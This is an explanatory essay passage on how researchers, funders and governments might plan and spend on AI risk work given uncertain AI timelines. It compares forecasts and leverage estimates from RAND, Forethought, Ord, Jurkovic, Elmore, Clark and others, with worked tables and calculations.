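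The third recommendation is to support AI research, infrastructure and training continuously, whatever the timeline. Stopping and starting would waste money, but this policy is more tied to timelines than RAND suggests, because funding that speeds up AI development can also bring the danger closer. RAND acknowledges in the same report that optimistic forecasts attract funding and may accelerate development.

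RAND wants governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on the longer forecasts. RAND does not want these events to trigger fixed responses, because the right threshold is hard to choose beforehand and people will dispute whether AI has crossed it. It points out that policy hardly changed when AI passed professional exams and topped benchmarks meant to last for years. That history also supports setting fixed responses, since governments had not committed to doing anything when AI passed those tests.

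A warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose AI automates half of AI research one year before it becomes dangerous, and a government waiting for this event learns of it six months late. The government then has six months left, which is enough to use its existing powers but probably not to pass a new law.

### Where effort might count most

People who work on AI risk often argue that they should concentrate on short timelines even if longer ones are more likely. If AI arrives soon, few others will have had time to help, and the risk that AI takes over is probably higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts both points but counters that a longer wait gives people time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem better.

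The note defines leverage as the good that a given effort would do if a particular timeline turned out to be right. It compares three: AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, by the end of 2035 or by the end of 2045. For work against AI takeover,

leverage = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover.

The second factor varies because people could avoid an AI takeover and still end up with a bad future. A few people might seize power, for example, or a war might destroy much of civilisation. The note's two authors each guessed how likely people are to avoid four such failures, then multiplied the probabilities. One author's guesses were:

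| If AI does not take over, chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group controlling nearly all resources | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people in power with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| No failure to think those values through or to bargain over them | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four | 21% | 27% | 16% |

The note gives 14% for 2045, although the four guesses multiply to 16%. The order of the dates is the same either way. By these figures, the future is worth about 1.3 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 rather than 2027, or about 1.5 times as much by the other author's figures. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

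Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well manage this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations exist and new researchers are trained. If takeoff is slower, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AIs that do research and remain under human control. Forethought concludes that work against AI takeover has the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away, with direct work best if it is closer to 2 years and funding best if it is closer to 10.

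For work that would improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups by people who control AI, Forethought instead tentatively recommends planning for timelines of more than ten years. This work is wasted if AI takes over, and Forethought expects a takeover to be less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on the problem and takeoff will be slower.

The two authors call many of their numbers guesses and say that on another day they might have put 2027 first. The numbers also depend heavily on their judgement that China is more likely to lead AI development if development takes longer, and that this would make the future worse. Their point that preventing one disaster is worth more if people are likely to survive the others depends less on the exact numbers.

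Leverage also has to be multiplied by probability. Forethought published its note in January 2026, ten months before METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who now thinks automation is twice as likely around 2027 as around 2035 should favour the earlier date, even with the 1.5 figure and the same reduction in risk for both dates. METR's report therefore strengthens the case for working on short timelines, although the figures in the table stay the same.

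### Books, campaigns and other slow projects

Ord considers two responses to uncertainty particularly bad. A minister might pick whichever plausible timeline is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister might wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when it is too late for more than a hasty response. In his essay for Forethought, Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to do more to prepare for AI arriving soon. He suspects that specialists in AI risk have the opposite problem, and may be counting on an early arrival instead of preparing for it as one possibility.

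Ord's own example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write and publish and to start influencing people. On his forecast, the book has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it loses a fifth of the value it would have with no deadline. That loss seldom changes the choice, since people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that if someone's best project takes five to ten years, it will still be their best about half the time after they take AI timelines into account.

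Slow projects can also grow. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. The effects of founding a research field or training students can grow in a similar way. A good portfolio for the whole community would include both slow and quick projects, even though any one person might work on only one.

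The projects also have to make sense in the world as it will be when they finish. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the US will have had at least one new president, different companies may lead the industry, and China may make its own advanced chips. A plan that depends on knowing today's chief executives could be excellent if AI arrives in 2027 but useless if it arrives in 2035. Ord also advises against statements that, if nothing dramatic happened for ten years, would discredit people who worry about AI.

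A week after METR's report, Jurkovic (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*. Jurkovic expects superintelligence in about early 2028 unless development slows down. If the leading company has not solved alignment by the time AI takes over its research, avoiding a catastrophe may require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that cannot produce results that quickly.

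For them, Jurkovic recommends persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for government, or lobbying California for a law or an executive order. Lobbying in Washington would become worthwhile after an incident about ten times as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. Technical researchers outside the companies could develop ways to measure AI progress and compute use, which a pause would need, or gather evidence of misalignment. Some people should still work on aligning and controlling the first automated researchers in case nobody slows down.

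The deadline follows from the readiness formula, which gives a measure even odds of being ready if its lead time plus the gap equals the median wait. November 2026 to early 2028 is about 15 months, so a 12-month campaign has at least even odds only if the gap is no more than three months. A campaign that fits the deadline may still fail. California's existing law on leading AI models took almost two years, and it is much milder than a pause. A quick campaign with a 5% chance of success may be worth less than a slower one that is more likely to succeed but also more likely to be late.

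Ord and Jurkovic disagree mostly because their forecasts differ. If the arrival date followed an exponential distribution with a median of two years, Ord's five-year book would keep only 18% of its value, and he might well write something shorter. If Jurkovic accepted Ord's one in five chance of arrival within five years, there would be little reason to restrict everyone to projects of 12 months or less.

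Jurkovic's forecast shows why changing plans with every new date is wasteful. The earlier post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* assumed a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 Jurkovic moved the median to the end of 2029, and in November moved it back to about the end of 2027. Someone who started a three-year project in February because of the later date would have been nine months into it when the date changed again.

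### Plans that don't depend on the date

Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that people should mostly stop adjusting their plans to forecasts. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause on developing the most capable models, and thinks the danger has been close enough to act on for years. If every new forecast changes a plan, the plan was probably too fragile. Elmore describes people abandoning projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spending months looking for something faster that turned out to be worse. They seem to assume that work counts only if finished before the median date.

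Suppose a project does one unit of good in its first year, two in its second and three in its third. Its organiser could instead spend a year looking for a faster project that then does two units a year:

| AI arrives after | Stay with the project | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 0 |
| Two years | 3 | 2 |
| Three years | 6 | 4 |

Staying is better for all three arrival dates, so the organiser doesn't need a forecast to decide. The result would be different for a project that achieves nothing until it is complete, such as a treaty or a new data centre with better security.

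A commenter agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around a median, but thought better forecasts were still useful because evidence-backed ones had persuaded officials to take AI seriously when they could have been working on many other problems. Elmore replied that precise dates cause panic and invite quibbles about the forecast. Both effects seem real, but they concern persuasion more than planning. As a guide to choosing measures, Elmore's argument is strongest for those that are useful whenever they start. A pause is a less clear example than it seems, since Gan's model suggests that its benefits depend heavily on when it happens and what researchers do in the meantime.

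Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *What if the timelines are correct?* that he had been recommending "no regret" actions, which would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. These were independent testing of AI models, better monitoring of the economy, more chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. But he had begun to worry that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027, and thought these actions would almost certainly not be enough if it did.

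Stronger measures have costs that people would regret if AI took longer:

| Stronger measure | What it would cost if AI took longer |
|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Work becomes slower and unpleasant, and companies may later abandon the precautions |
| Compulsory outside testing before release | Development slows, and political opposition grows |
| Dramatic public warnings or demonstrations of misuse | People stop listening if nothing happens, and somebody may copy the misuse |

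Clark offers no solution. Part of the problem, as the readiness formula shows, is that a measure that would be useful if ready can still have little chance of being ready in time. If a network of independent testers takes five years to build, it has a 90% chance of being ready in time under the 5-to-25-year distribution and a 9% chance under the exponential one. RAND recommends similar investments but concedes that many of them might not mature in time on the shortest timelines.

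Some of the regret is avoidable. A company could prepare and rehearse extreme security measures without imposing them on everyone every day, and a legislature could require outside testing only for models above a certain capability. Preparing is less of a burden than acting, and it allows faster action if the shorter forecast turns out to be right. This works badly for public warnings, because preparing a warning doesn't make people believe it.

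### Spreading effort over time

After choosing measures, funders and researchers still have to decide how much to do now and how much to save for later. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and on risks that might come early. His reasons are that nobody knows when each risk will arrive, additional work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. He suggests that people might be neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon. He considers these scenarios relatively unlikely, but argues that they deserve attention because there would be no second chance to address them.

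For example, suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving soon, when 100 people will have worked on the risk, and an 80% chance of arriving in nine years, when 1,000 will have. If one more person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already working, the expected values are

0.2 × 1/100 = 0.002 for the early scenario,

0.8 × 1/1,000 = 0.0008 for the late one.

The early scenario deserves the extra person although it is only a quarter as likely.

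But that person could also spend the time recruiting and training others for the late scenario. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a group grows to between 2.4 and 7.5 times its size in nine years. The late scenario would overtake the early one at about 11% growth a year, near the bottom of the range. Some of that growth would happen without that person's help, however, so the return on recruiting is probably lower than the community's growth rate.

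Saving a resource for later is worthwhile only if it grows fast enough to offset the risk of waiting. Under the exponential distribution with a median of two years, the danger has a 29% chance of arriving in any given year, so a resource saved for a year must grow by more than 41%, since 0.71 × 1.41 is about 1. Few donors' investments grow that fast, and the number of trained researchers doesn't either. Under the 5-to-25-year distribution, if the point of no return comes two years before the danger arrives, people could wait three years without any risk of passing it.

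Computing power can grow fast enough to make waiting worthwhile by this measure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) considers whether a company should use its safety compute early or late in takeoff. In its scenario, a 5% share of compute provides twice as much computing power after six months. It may therefore be worth saving money for compute even when it is not worth saving money for salaries. But saving does not help with research that has to be done in sequence.

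*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a more complete model for philanthropists. The donor spends money on safety research and on influence over AI development, both with diminishing returns. The model also includes the growth of the donor's capital, a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a possible "fire alarm", an event shortly before AGI that reveals its arrival date and prompts the donor to spend everything left.

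Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that donors as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that donors actually spend no more than 3%. In most cases, their best schedule did 5% to 15% better than spending only the interest. That gain is fairly small, and it is based on forecasts made in 2022, before ChatGPT. Without investment returns, a fund that spends 3% of its money a year has 94% left after two years, while one that spends 35% has 42%. If AGI arrived then, the first fund's remaining money would help only if there was a clear warning beforehand and still something useful to spend it on.

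In the model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, effort peaks after the single most likely year for AGI. This can be reasonable because most of the probability can lie after that year, as in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast. A later peak also lets more people take part while the community is growing faster than the remaining chance of arrival is falling. On an exponential forecast, arrival is most likely at the start, so any peak in effort comes after it. One commenter on the paper found the late peak so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model, but these cases show that it need not.
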